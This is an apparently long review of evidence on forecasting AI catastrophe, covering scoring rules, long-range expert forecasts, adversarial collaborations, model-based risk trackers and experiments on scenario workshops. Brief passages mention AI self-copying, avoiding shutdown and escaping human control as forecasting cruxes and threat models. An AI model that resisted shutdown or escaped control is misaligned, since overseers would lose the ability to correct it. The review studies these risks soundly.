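Karger and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). In the example above, its expected penalty for saying 0.1% instead of 1% is about 70 times its penalty for saying 51% instead of 50%. But it doesn't supply the missing data. If none of the 100 events happens, the forecaster who said 0.1% also gets the better logarithmic score.

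### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

People may still be able to forecast decades ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues went back to forecasts Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997. Participants had estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare that it had nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated how likely various borders were to change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

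On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, on a 0-to-1 scale where lower is better, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. Over 10 and 25 years, they easily beat a forecast of no change and also beat one based on the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and others 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Errors grew about two and a half times faster with time on borders than on nuclear weapons.

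So expertise can help over 25 years, at least on some subjects. The sample was small, though. Only 4 of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were specialists in nuclear weapons. Participants worked quickly, on a scale with steps of 10 percentage points, and were told to write zero for any probability closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, someone who believes 0.1% and someone who believes 3% would both write zero, and most arguments about AI risk are over differences like that.

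To be fair to forecasters, Tetlock and colleagues also chose questions about things that change slowly, for known reasons, and in 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years. A specialist could look at a country's reactors and its quarrels with its neighbours and compare it with earlier cases, but the first AI catastrophe would have no earlier ones to compare it with.

Even these results depend on how history happened to turn out. The specialists' advantage grew when Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon by 2022, but disappeared when they rescored them as if there had been a nuclear war.

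### Looking for questions that would change minds

Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2100, but people who disagree about them might be able to identify events they expect to see sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

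A group worried about AI and a group of sceptics forecast the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse in which the world's population stayed below a million, or its economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so the discussions don't explain all of that group's small change.

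Participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change their minds and most of which would resolve by 2030. The institute measured how much a person should expect the answer to each question to shift their estimate. In one example, a worried participant puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of resolving "yes". A "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two estimates must average 25%, since otherwise she should change her estimate before hearing the answer. For at least half of each group, the best question was 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

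One of the best cruxes for both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics said a demonstration would move them more than theoretical arguments had, while worried participants would become somewhat less worried if years passed without one. But the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or about 5%. Many subjects people argue about, such as AI's near-term economic effects, were weak cruxes.

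Evidence could still settle the argument. The 5% is an average over possible answers, and a surprising answer could move people much further. The institute had also picked people who disagreed strongly, and it invites others to suggest better questions. But 22 people with a strong interest in finding a decisive question looked for two months without finding one.

The two groups agreed more than a reader would expect from their headline numbers. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 88% and 90%. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. But the sceptics didn't expect AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future until about 2450, while the worried group expected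 this in about 2045.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about speed. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. Both base rates are sensible, and no event before 2030 will show which one applies.

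### When the size of the loss matters

The writer and former trader Nassim Taleb has a more basic objection, which applies even to a perfectly calibrated forecaster. In 2022, he and his co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade" when applied to risks with "fat tails", where rare, huge losses make up most of the total. They argued that single probabilities mislead people about such risks.

Suppose an AI accident has a 10% chance of killing at least 100 people, a 1% chance of killing at least 1,000, a 0.1% chance of killing at least 10,000, and so on. Each tenfold step then adds about 23 to the expected number of deaths, and there are nearly eight such steps between 100 people and everyone alive. A forecaster could be excellent at predicting whether an accident will kill at least 100 people and still miss most of the danger, because that question doesn't distinguish 101 deaths from a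 billion.

Taleb and his co-authors would rather use extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and rare events, and take precautions against risks that could spread without limit. For AI, that might mean a government restricting a technology without first agreeing whether its chance of disaster is 0.1% or 3%.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that superforecasting was never meant to measure such tail risks. The IARPA tournaments deliberately used questions about events that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of happening. They also argue that supporters of precaution rely on probabilities they don't state. People can tell a story in which almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, ends the world. A government that takes precautions against some of these stories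 and ignores others has already judged which ones are too improbable to act on.

The reply seems right about this, but it shows only that people need rough probabilities, not that forecasters can supply good ones. A government may need to know that AI is more likely than a particle accelerator to cause a disaster without needing to know whether the AI risk is 0.38% or 3%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers accept that the benefits of selecting and training forecasters should shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

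Some of their own illustrative figures also help Taleb. They treat forecasts as an alarm, which can be set to go off more or less readily:

| Share of real events the alarm catches | False alarms, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The false-alarm columns show the share of non-events that set off the alarm. Superforecasters halve the false alarms if catching half of the real events is enough. But someone who must not miss a catastrophe will choose something like the bottom row, where the alarm goes off nearly all the time regardless of who sets it.

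### Asking AI models every week

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which collects probability forecasts from four leading AI models and reports the median. Each model does its own web research and gives a short explanation, and the forecasts are updated weekly. At launch, the median forecast for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

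These figures are higher than the expert panel's, and they also change more over time. The experts' medians work out at a fairly steady 0.06–0.09% a year for the rest of the century, compared with nearly 0.3% a year between 2030 and 2050 for the models, and about half that afterwards. The experts may expect a steady risk, or they may have picked a small number and scaled it up for longer periods.

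The four models also disagreed, with estimates for 2050 ranging from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). Their answers probably aren't independent, since all four can find the same published estimates on the web.

In support of AIRO, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that AI has matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. But that record comes from questions whose answers become known, and among humans such records were almost no help in deciding whose long-range estimates to believe. Harford later gave AIRO's estimate for 2050 as less than 5%. If the estimate had fallen since the launch, no event could show whether the new one was better than the old.

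Other parts of AIRO are easier to check. On 10 September, the models' median forecast was that on 10 March 2027 the best AI system would score 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of what AI systems can do. Anyone can look up the result. The models also estimated that the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 would be 1.42 times as high if capabilities rose to the 75th percentile of their forecasts, but nobody can check that multiplier, even after the score is known.

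AIRO also forecasts smaller harms from AI incidents, including cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. It counts economic damage and illness as well as deaths, and treats $220 billion in damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths. Such harms may happen often enough for researchers to score the forecasts, although people will argue about whether AI caused them. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from them.

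How well small AI disasters predict large ones depends on whether they have the same causes. Losses from AI-assisted fraud may help predict larger losses from fraud, but they are much less useful for predicting the harm from an AI system that escapes human control. Small disasters could even make large ones less likely. Some forecasters on the expert panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity, so a decade with several deadly accidents might be followed by a safer one.

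## Do scenarios make people's probability judgements better or worse?

There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so people who estimate the risk mostly reason from stories about how one could happen. A story can improve an estimate by drawing attention to a danger the forecaster had overlooked, but it can also make the danger feel more likely than it is. In most experiments that measured accuracy, scenarios either made no difference or made forecasts worse. The main exception is a course that taught forecasters to use scenarios and probability together.

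### How a story can mislead

Suppose a scenario about a companion chatbot has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story gets this far |
| --- | --- |
| A company replaces the model behind its chatbot | 70% |
| Users notice that the chatbot's personality has changed | 49% |
| Some teenagers become badly distressed | 34% |
| A newspaper reports one of the cases | 24% |
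| A regulator opens an investigation | 17% |

If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole scenario has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵). A reader who finds every step believable may still conclude that the whole scenario will probably happen. Adding a detail makes a scenario more vivid but less probable, because one more thing has to happen. For a five-step scenario to have an even chance, each step would need a probability of about 87%.

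The regulator could also investigate for some other reason, so the chance of an investigation is higher than 17%. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss a harm just because one detailed story about it is far-fetched. Similarly, *AI 2027* could contain accurate numbers even though events were very unlikely to follow the whole scenario.

Splitting an outcome into parts can also distort an estimate. A forecaster might give a 30% chance that the regulator will open an investigation by the end of 2028. The organisers then ask what the first investigation might mainly be about. He gives 15% to a software update, 12% to leaked conversations, 15% to a teenager's death and 13% to poor age checks. These add up to 55%, but they should total no more than 30%, because they are all ways for the same event to happen.

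Perhaps he had forgotten about age checks and 30% was too low. But his 55% for an investigation and 70% for no investigation add up to 125%, which can't be right. If the organisers scale everything down to 100%, the chance of an investigation becomes 44%. If they also ask for ways in which the regulator might not investigate, he may raise his estimate for no investigation from 70% to 90%, and scaling then gives a 38% chance of an investigation. The answer depends on which outcome the organisers break into more scenarios. A workshop on AI risks usually lists many ways for things to go wrong and few for them to go right, which tends to make harm look more likely.

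### Experts who could imagine too much

Tetlock tested scenario exercises on the political experts in his 2005 book. Consultants were selling such exercises to businesses as a cure for overconfidence. Econlib (2006) quotes his description of how the consultants ask clients to "stretch their conceptions of the possible" and then write full stories about how each future could come about. Tetlock called the open-minded experts, who had forecast best, "foxes", and those who relied on one big theory "hedgehogs". There was good reason to expect that imagining more futures would make hedgehogs more like foxes.

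Scenarios most easily misled the foxes, the experts who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory. LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* that shares the book's title, reports that people thought a future more likely once they had imagined it. The effect was larger for specialists than for professionals from other fields, and larger for futures that involved change than for those that didn't. The probabilities people gave to alternative futures added up to significantly more than 100%, and adding detail made this worse.

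Scenarios probably affected foxes more than hedgehogs because foxes take unfamiliar ideas seriously. Hedgehogs can reject a story that doesn't fit their theory, while foxes find something plausible in each story and raise its probability without lowering the probabilities of the others enough. Specialists may have had a similar problem because they know enough to fill in convincing details.

Showing the experts their faulty arithmetic didn't always undo the effect. Hedgehogs tended to go back to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, but foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had come up with during it. LeCompte also reports limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially those of foxes. The evidence that scenarios made experts' probabilities inconsistent is stronger.

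Tetlock's experts already tended to overestimate how much would change, so encouraging them to imagine more change was unlikely to help. Forecasters of AI progress have mostly underestimated it. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and they might have done better if they had first spent an afternoon imagining how it could win one.

Scenario exercises did reduce hindsight bias, which makes people remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were. After exercises about past conditions, experts remembered their forecasts more correctly, though still not perfectly. But when they imagined alternative histories, the probabilities they gave again added up to far more than 100%.

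### More confident, less confident or neither

A scenario could also help by making people less sure of themselves. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managerial judgement, all with students.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about how scenarios affect confidence. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked business students to forecast quantities such as profit margins. After using scenarios, they were less confident and gave wider ranges. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates for forecasts up to 50 years ahead, on topics such as Chicago's murder rate. Those who used scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control group, and his students knew more about the topics they were forecasting.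 Either difference might explain the disagreement. Neither result shows that scenarios made the forecasts more accurate.

In the third experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf found that scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described differently. Participants also said they had made better decisions, but this is weak evidence because they were judging themselves.

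To study experts making real decisions, Phadnis and colleagues ran one-day workshops at a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency in the United States. The agencies had invited experts from freight companies, government and elsewhere to advise on investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years.

A few days before the workshops at the state department and the port, each expert answered an online questionnaire asking whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios and sent them a brochure about it. At the workshops, people with the same scenario watched a video about it and discussed what it would mean for the region. They then used poker chips to show which investments would be most useful or wasteful in that future, and answered the questionnaire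 again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the results and answered the questionnaire a third time.

The table compares the first and last answers.

| | State transport department | Ocean port |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judgements compared | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 189 (55%) | 198 (70%) |
| Confidence before | 46% "highly certain" | 0.811 on average |
| Confidence after | 46% "highly certain" | 0.814 on average |

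A judgement counted as changed if the expert altered either the recommendation or their confidence in it. More than half of the judgements changed, but the experts as a group were no more or less confident than before. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that scenarios may not cure experts' overconfidence.

It's hard to say how many of these changes the scenarios caused, because there was no control group. The agencies wanted advice from everyone, so all the experts used scenarios. People who answer the same question twice within a week often give slightly different answers anyway. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the state department's had four, so experts at the port could record smaller changes, which may be why more of their judgements changed.

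The direction of the changes is more informative. After experts at the port had worked with a single scenario, 63% of their changed judgements about investments useful in that scenario became more favourable, and 69% of those about investments wasteful in it became less favourable. The researchers had assigned the scenarios at random, so being given one was no evidence that it was likely. An expert could still have learned something from the discussion, but it is worrying that advice about the next 30 years moved towards whichever scenario an expert had been given. The result is a little circular, though, because the same experts had decided which investments were useful.

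Experts who began completely certain changed only 37% of their judgements at the port, compared with 71% for the whole group. Scenarios may therefore have little effect on the people who most need to doubt themselves. But these experts also had less room to change, because they couldn't become more certain.

At the federal agency, 27 experts chose between more and less flexible ways to invest. After they had seen several scenarios, the share of answers favouring the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%. This is probably the best result for scenario planning in the three studies, since flexibility is useful when nobody knows what will happen. However, the questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, so some experts may have guessed that the day of scenarios was supposed to teach them to prefer those options.

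### Teaching forecasters to use scenarios

Unlike the transport studies, the Good Judgment Project's comparison of scenario training, probability training and no training had a control group and questions with known answers. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the scenario course as similar to training that intelligence analysts already received. Forecasters learned to challenge their assumptions, identify the main causes, and consider the best and worst cases before settling on a range.

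The course also taught them that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%, and warned them against predicting too much change. Tetlock had found both mistakes in his earlier experiments. If the course improved accuracy, some of the improvement may have come from this advice rather than from the scenarios.

Mellers and colleagues found that scenario training did make forecasters more accurate, but that probability training helped more. These are average Brier scores from the first year, on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better:

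| Forecasters and period | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone, first week | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, middle two weeks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Alone, last week | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Team, first week | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Team, middle two weeks | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Team, last week | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Scenario training was almost as good as probability training in the first week of a question, but made no difference in the middle weeks. Perhaps imagining several futures helps most before much news is available. The differences are small, so this is only a guess.

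Chang and colleagues also looked at a smaller group of 384 first-year forecasters who had each attempted more than 30 questions. The two courses did equally well in this group, with scenario training improving scores by 11% and probability training by 10% compared with no training. The larger sample deserves more weight, but both analyses suggest that scenario training is better than no training. The project combined the two courses in the second year, so it never repeated the comparison.

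In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles they had used. Those who compared an event with similar past events were more accurate, while thinking about "wildcards, accidents, and black swans" made no clear difference. But forecasters chose the principles themselves, and similar past events may be easier to find for easy questions.

### Best cases and worst cases

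Scenarios made forecasts worse in an experiment reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). The researchers showed 68 business students graphs of weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast the next week's demand. Some students also read a best-case and a worst-case scenario for each product. For one phone, the best case described good reviews and happy customers, and the worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

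The researchers had generated the graphs by adding random noise to a constant demand of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Who made the forecast | Average error, in units |
| --- | --- |
| Forecasting software | 10.7 |
| Students without scenarios | 16.9 |
| Students with mildly worded scenarios | 24.3 |
| Students with strongly worded scenarios | 23.4 |

Students who read about both extremes seem to have believed whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph and discounted the other, rather than becoming more cautious. A random rise looked more meaningful when a scenario explained it. In the less noisy graphs, a final value 10 units above average raised the forecasts of students with scenarios by about 15 units, compared with about 11 for students without them.

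The scenarios didn't reduce the students' overconfidence either, and they led to worse decisions about how many units to produce. Yet the students who read the scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting. People who enjoy a scenario workshop and say it improved their thinking could be making the same mistake.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage because none of the stories affected demand. A real dispute with a supplier might well affect sales, and a forecaster would be right to take it into account. Goodwin and colleagues showed that people have trouble ignoring a story that contains no information. This matters for AI because nobody can yet tell which stories about it contain useful information.

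Asking people to think of their own extremes didn't help either. Bloom, Codreanu and Fletcher (2025), in *Rationalizing Firm Forecasts*, surveyed thousands of American firms, most of them small, and paid them a bonus if their forecast of the next three months' sales was within 10% of the actual figure. Only 18% of forecasts earned the bonus, and the average forecast was about 16% too high.

In two rounds of the survey, the researchers randomly chose some firms to think through a range of outcomes just before making their main forecast. These firms gave their lowest, low, middle, high and highest possible sales, with a probability for each. The other firms answered the same question after their main forecast. Across 2,480 responses, the order had no measurable effect on accuracy, optimism or overconfidence. Among firms that made their main forecast first, 19.8% won the bonus, and the estimated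 effect of thinking through the range first was −0.6 percentage points.

The trial can't rule out a small benefit, since the margin of error allows for an improvement of up to about 2.5 points. That would at least match the two-point increase in the success rate from having firms look up their recent sales before forecasting, an intervention that did work. The scenario prompt was also very brief. Owners had to enter numbers but didn't have to explain what could cause sales to collapse or double. The result is a good reason to expect little from adding a best-case and worst-case box to a form, but it is weak evidence about a day-long workshop.

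### "Scenarios are not forecasts"

Many scenario planners would object that these experiments judge scenarios by the wrong standard. Goodwin and colleagues themselves write that "Scenarios are not forecasts". In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) explain that managers whose strategy has worked for years tend to keep following it after the world has changed, and that scenario planning is meant to break this habit. Like Shell's planners, they object to assigning probabilities without a complete list of outcomes. On this view, a workshop succeeds if it leaves an organisation better prepared for surprises, even if none of its scenarios happens.

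A scenario that exaggerates a danger can still help if it prompts preparation that is cheap or useful in many different futures. For example, a scenario about the sudden shutdown of a chatbot companion might lead a government to require companies to give users a month's notice. Officials don't need to know whether the chance of a sudden shutdown is 5% or 20% to adopt that rule.

But there is little evidence that scenarios make organisations better prepared. There are at least 23 ways to create scenarios, and researchers have tested few of them, according to Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues. They disagree with scholars who think experiments are too simple to capture what happens in a real organisation, and argue that researchers can still test parts of the process. The experts' shift towards flexible investments is encouraging, but nobody has shown that it led to better transport.

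Preparation also uses money that could be spent on other things, so the probability of the harm matters. Suppose a ministry could spend £1 million to prevent a harm that would cost £20 million. This is worth doing only if the harm has more than a 5% chance of happening. If the true chance is 2% but a vivid scenario leads officials to put it at 10%, the ministry will spend £1 million to avoid an expected loss of £400,000, perhaps instead of funding something more useful.

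Telling readers that a scenario isn't a prediction may not stop them from treating it as one. Tetlock's experts judged futures more likely after imagining them, and participants in the experiment about coronavirus and house prices hardly distinguished "plausible" from "probable". Cautious wording may not help much either. Goodwin and colleagues' students made similar errors whether a scenario described slightly higher demand as possible or as "strongly" expected, although the researchers acknowledge that the two versions may have been too alike. If a workshop's report describes nine ways companion chatbots could hurt teenagers and one way they could help, a minister may well conclude that harm is likely, even if the introduction warns against drawing that conclusion.

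## Which methods find AI harms that nobody had listed?

A workshop that makes a harm look too likely can still be useful if nobody had thought of the harm before. Recent studies of AI risk workshops suggest that the harms people write down depend on who takes part, what they read beforehand and what instructions they are given. There is much weaker evidence that any method finds harms that are both new and real, because the researchers mostly measured whether ideas looked new.

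### Counts, ratings and lists

The simplest measure is the number of risks a group lists. A longer list is more likely to include something new, but it can also be longer because it repeats itself. The simulated participants used by Fröhling and colleagues listed 27 risks of AI toys. Even after a language model had removed duplicates, the list counted a decline in critical thinking skills, underdeveloped critical analytical skills, and deficiencies in critical reasoning as three separate risks.

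Experts' novelty ratings depend on how well each expert knows the subject. Comparing the ideas with an existing list of AI risks also involves judgment, because the result depends on how finely the list divides the risks. If a list includes "mental harm", a researcher could say that it already covers a teenager's grief over a software update, whereas with a more detailed list the same grief would count as a new harm.

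None of these measures shows that a harm is real, because a made-up claim can also be new to every expert and missing from every list. The claim that chatbots will make teenagers left-handed is an example. Experts would presumably call it implausible, but that is also an opinion, and a real harm that nobody has seen yet may sound implausible too.

### People against simulated agents

Fröhling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison between people and AI. They chose four products, from one in wide use to one that doesn't exist:

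- a companion chatbot
- a soft toy that answers children's questions about science
- a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative
- a "death app" that would match people who want to end their lives with providers

For each product, six simulated agents worked separately through the three rounds of a futures wheel. All six used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but each was given a different attitude to AI, such as "alarmed", "curious" or "enthusiastic". In a trial without these attitudes, over 90% of the final consequences were harmful. The researchers repeated the process 30 times per product, and the number of different risks stopped growing after about 20 runs, so more runs with the same model would probably not have found many more.

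The human participants were 42 experts and 42 laypeople, who each worked alone on a website. Six experts and six laypeople considered each product without help. For every product except the chatbot, another six experts and six laypeople could ask an AI for suggestions. The experts included educators for the toy, psychologists for the griefbot, and doctors and nurses for the death app.

A panel of 170 experts then rated the risks identified by the agents, and a different panel of 120 rated those identified by the people. Neither panel knew where the risks had come from, which prevents bias for or against AI. But because no panel rated both sets, some of the differences in ratings could come from the raters.

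The table gives the number of risks for three products, with the share that raters considered systemic in brackets.

| Product | Agents | Experts alone | Laypeople alone | Experts with AI | Laypeople with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI toy | 27 (100%) | 10 (40%) | 14 (43%) | 23 (35%) | 13 (31%) |
| Griefbot | 32 (97%) | 17 (12%) | 18 (43%) | 33 (24%) | 33 (24%) |
| Death app | 26 (92%) | 7 (100%) | 20 (50%) | 32 (63%) | 23 (30%) |

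The 43% figure for laypeople who considered the griefbot is doubtful, because the paper also appears to count four systemic risks out of 18, which would be 22%. With either figure, the agents produced far more systemic risks than people did, but they didn't always produce more risks overall. For the companion chatbot, the paper's breakdown by category shows 30 risks from the six experts and 25 from the agents.

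The agents had an advantage on the systemic measure because their instructions for the last round defined a systemic consequence based on the European Union's rules for AI, and the raters used the EU's definition too. The agents wrote that "traditional mourning rituals lose legal and cultural recognition", while one layperson wrote that children "will remain stupid". The comparison therefore partly tested who could write in the style of an official risk assessment.

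The raters also disagreed more than the table shows. For these three products, individual raters called the agents' risks systemic in 78% to 86% of their judgements. A smaller group of specialists called about 75% of the risks systemic.

Novelty ratings hardly differed. Raters scored their agreement that a risk was "novel - not heard before" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Product | Agents | People alone | People with AI |
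| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI toy | 2.88 | 3.11 | 2.75 |
| Griefbot | 2.95 | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| Death app | 2.88 | 2.98 | 2.84 |

In this table, no difference between agents and people is statistically significant. According to the paper's main text, people's risks mostly scored between 1 and 2.3 for novelty and originality, but the paper's detailed results don't support this. However, the agents scored significantly higher than people in four of six comparisons on a related question, whether a risk was ingenious, imaginative or surprising.

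All but one of the novelty scores are below 3, so the average rater leaned towards having heard of these risks before, as one would expect with a language model trained on existing text. Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' risks are rearrangements of what people have already anticipated, not true "unknown unknowns". The agents are therefore an easy way to get a broad list of known worries, which is useful but isn't the same as finding new ones.

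### What specialists added

Seven specialists reviewed the lists for the toy, the griefbot and the death app. The paper calls them "domain leaders", although four of them were doctoral candidates. They set aside risks that they found too vague, too general or not really caused by the product. One dismissed data breaches because they happen with any AI. They also added 19 risks that they thought were missing, including these:

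- A child tells the toy that someone is hurting them, and the school and the police never hear about it.
- Some communities turn against a toy that gets girls interested in science.
- Griefbots take over funeral arrangements, which families and religious communities used to handle.
- Someone uses data about a bereavement for blackmail.
- The death app encourages a grey market in drugs.
- Local governments use the death app to put pressure on vulnerable people.

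The child's unheard disclosure is probably the study's best find, because it describes exactly what goes wrong and a company could act on it. The closest item on the agents' list, that monitoring of children's development "becomes ineffective at scale", is too vague to help a designer much. The agents also produced no environmental risks, and it was a specialist who pointed out that millions of talking toys would become electronic waste.

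Some of the additions are more specific versions of earlier ideas. The agents had already written that vulnerable people would face "systemic coercion", and experts who used AI had listed underground services for assisted dying. The specialists had read a list before adding to it, and several said this saved them from starting with a blank page. Nobody asked a similar group to work without the list, so the study can't show how many of the 19 the specialists would have thought of anyway.

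### A different list to start from

Zhou and colleagues tested whether starting from an AI-generated list helps a group. They randomly assigned their 11 teams of young chatbot users to read one of two lists before drawing their wheels. Five teams read 20 risks written by AI practitioners. The other six read 20 risks from a network of simulated "stakeholders", such as a parent, a pharmacist and a policymaker. The table shows the average number of risks each team then added.

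| Ring of the wheel | Practitioners' list | AI-generated list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The difference is entirely in the second and third rings, where people usually find it harder to think of consequences. Perhaps the AI-generated list covered the obvious consequences and left the teams free to go further.

This result compares two starting lists. Every team drew a futures wheel, so it doesn't show that futures wheels find more harms than other methods. It also depends on very few teams, and the paper gives no significance test. If one of the six teams had been unusually talkative and listed 15 extra risks, the average would have risen by 2.5, nearly half of the gap.

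The AI-generated list also had more technical risks, such as the chatbot missing signs of a crisis, with ten to the practitioners' six. Teams that read the AI-generated list then named an average of 3.5 risks about failures and limitations of AI systems, while the other teams named none. The list may have led them to consider a new subject, or they may have developed what they had just read. Zhou and colleagues counted and categorised the teams' risks but didn't report novelty ratings for them.

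The practitioners' list included one risk that the AI-generated list lacked: "Users may feel harmed if the chatbot changes." A team that started from the AI-generated list, which seemed better, would have had to think of this harm itself.

Before the team study, Zhou and colleagues had scored how novel the AI-generated risks seemed. Their best network scored 3.48 out of 5, compared with 2.32 for a single language model acting as an expert. But they scored only risks that matched one of the 244 that human practitioners had already listed, so any harm that no practitioner had thought of would have been left out.

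In the matching, only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks (44%) resembled anything the AI systems had produced. Some of the other 136 may have been poor ideas, but an organisation that replaced its workshop with a language model would have missed all of them.

### Help during the session

An AI system can also help while a group is working. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) reports on ten workshops with 54 people. Each team considered either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half the workshops had an AI tool that could offer hints, refine ideas, group notes and find real incidents.

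| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Novelty (1 to 3) | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.70 |

Teams with the tool listed somewhat more risks, but the risks weren't significantly more novel. The numbers come from very few groups, with one workshop for each of the ten combinations of product, method and AI help.

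In the study by Govers and colleagues, people seemed to come up with more systemic and longer-term risks than the AI, which mostly pointed out problems with the model's abilities. Fröhling and colleagues found the opposite. The instructions probably explain the difference. Fröhling's agents had to follow each consequence until it affected society. The tool used by Govers and colleagues checked the team's notes against six existing risk categories and suggested risks for any they had missed. This is a good way to avoid forgetting a known harm, but it is unlikely to turn up a harm outside those categories.

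Teams mostly used the tool when they had run out of ideas or time. One participant said that under time pressure, people became "less critical of what the tool said". Another said that nobody in the group wanted to use it until they had come up with their own ideas. That order seems sensible, since a group can't easily forget the AI's suggestions once it has seen them.

In the first six workshops, Govers and colleagues also compared futures wheels with unstructured brainstorming and with empathy mapping, in which a team imagines what a particular person sees, hears, thinks and feels. They found a clear advantage for the two structured methods and dropped unstructured brainstorming from the remaining workshops. This comparison is closer to a test of the wheel itself than the study of starting lists, but it had only two workshops per method, and a general advantage in quality is not evidence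 that the structured methods found new harms.

### What the public notices

Laypeople live with the consequences of AI, so they might notice harms that experts overlook. Mun, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 295 people in the United States for *Particip-AI* (2024). Each participant imagined uses for AI now and in five to ten years, then chose the use that seemed likely to change the most. They described what could go wrong if people misused it, if it worked badly, and if nobody developed it.

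Mun and colleagues compared the public's answers with a list of harms written by experts. The public added, or described in more detail, distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. One participant worried that bad medical AI would reduce trust in doctors. About 5% to 6% of participants mentioned distrust of institutions, depending on whether the question was about misuse or poor performance. The experts listed harms that the public rarely mentioned, such as environmental damage and the treatment of people who produce data for AI. These differences are a good argument for asking both groups.

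A harm missing from one expert list may not be new. Fröhling's agents later listed a collapse of trust in educational institutions, so a language model could produce a similar worry from existing text.

The method of analysis could also hide unusual answers. The researchers created categories from about a quarter of the responses and had GPT-4 apply them to the rest. They reported the most common themes, along with a small category for answers that didn't fit. This works well for finding out what worries the public, but if only one person in 295 has seen a particular harm, it will be in that small category, and someone will have to read those answers to find it.

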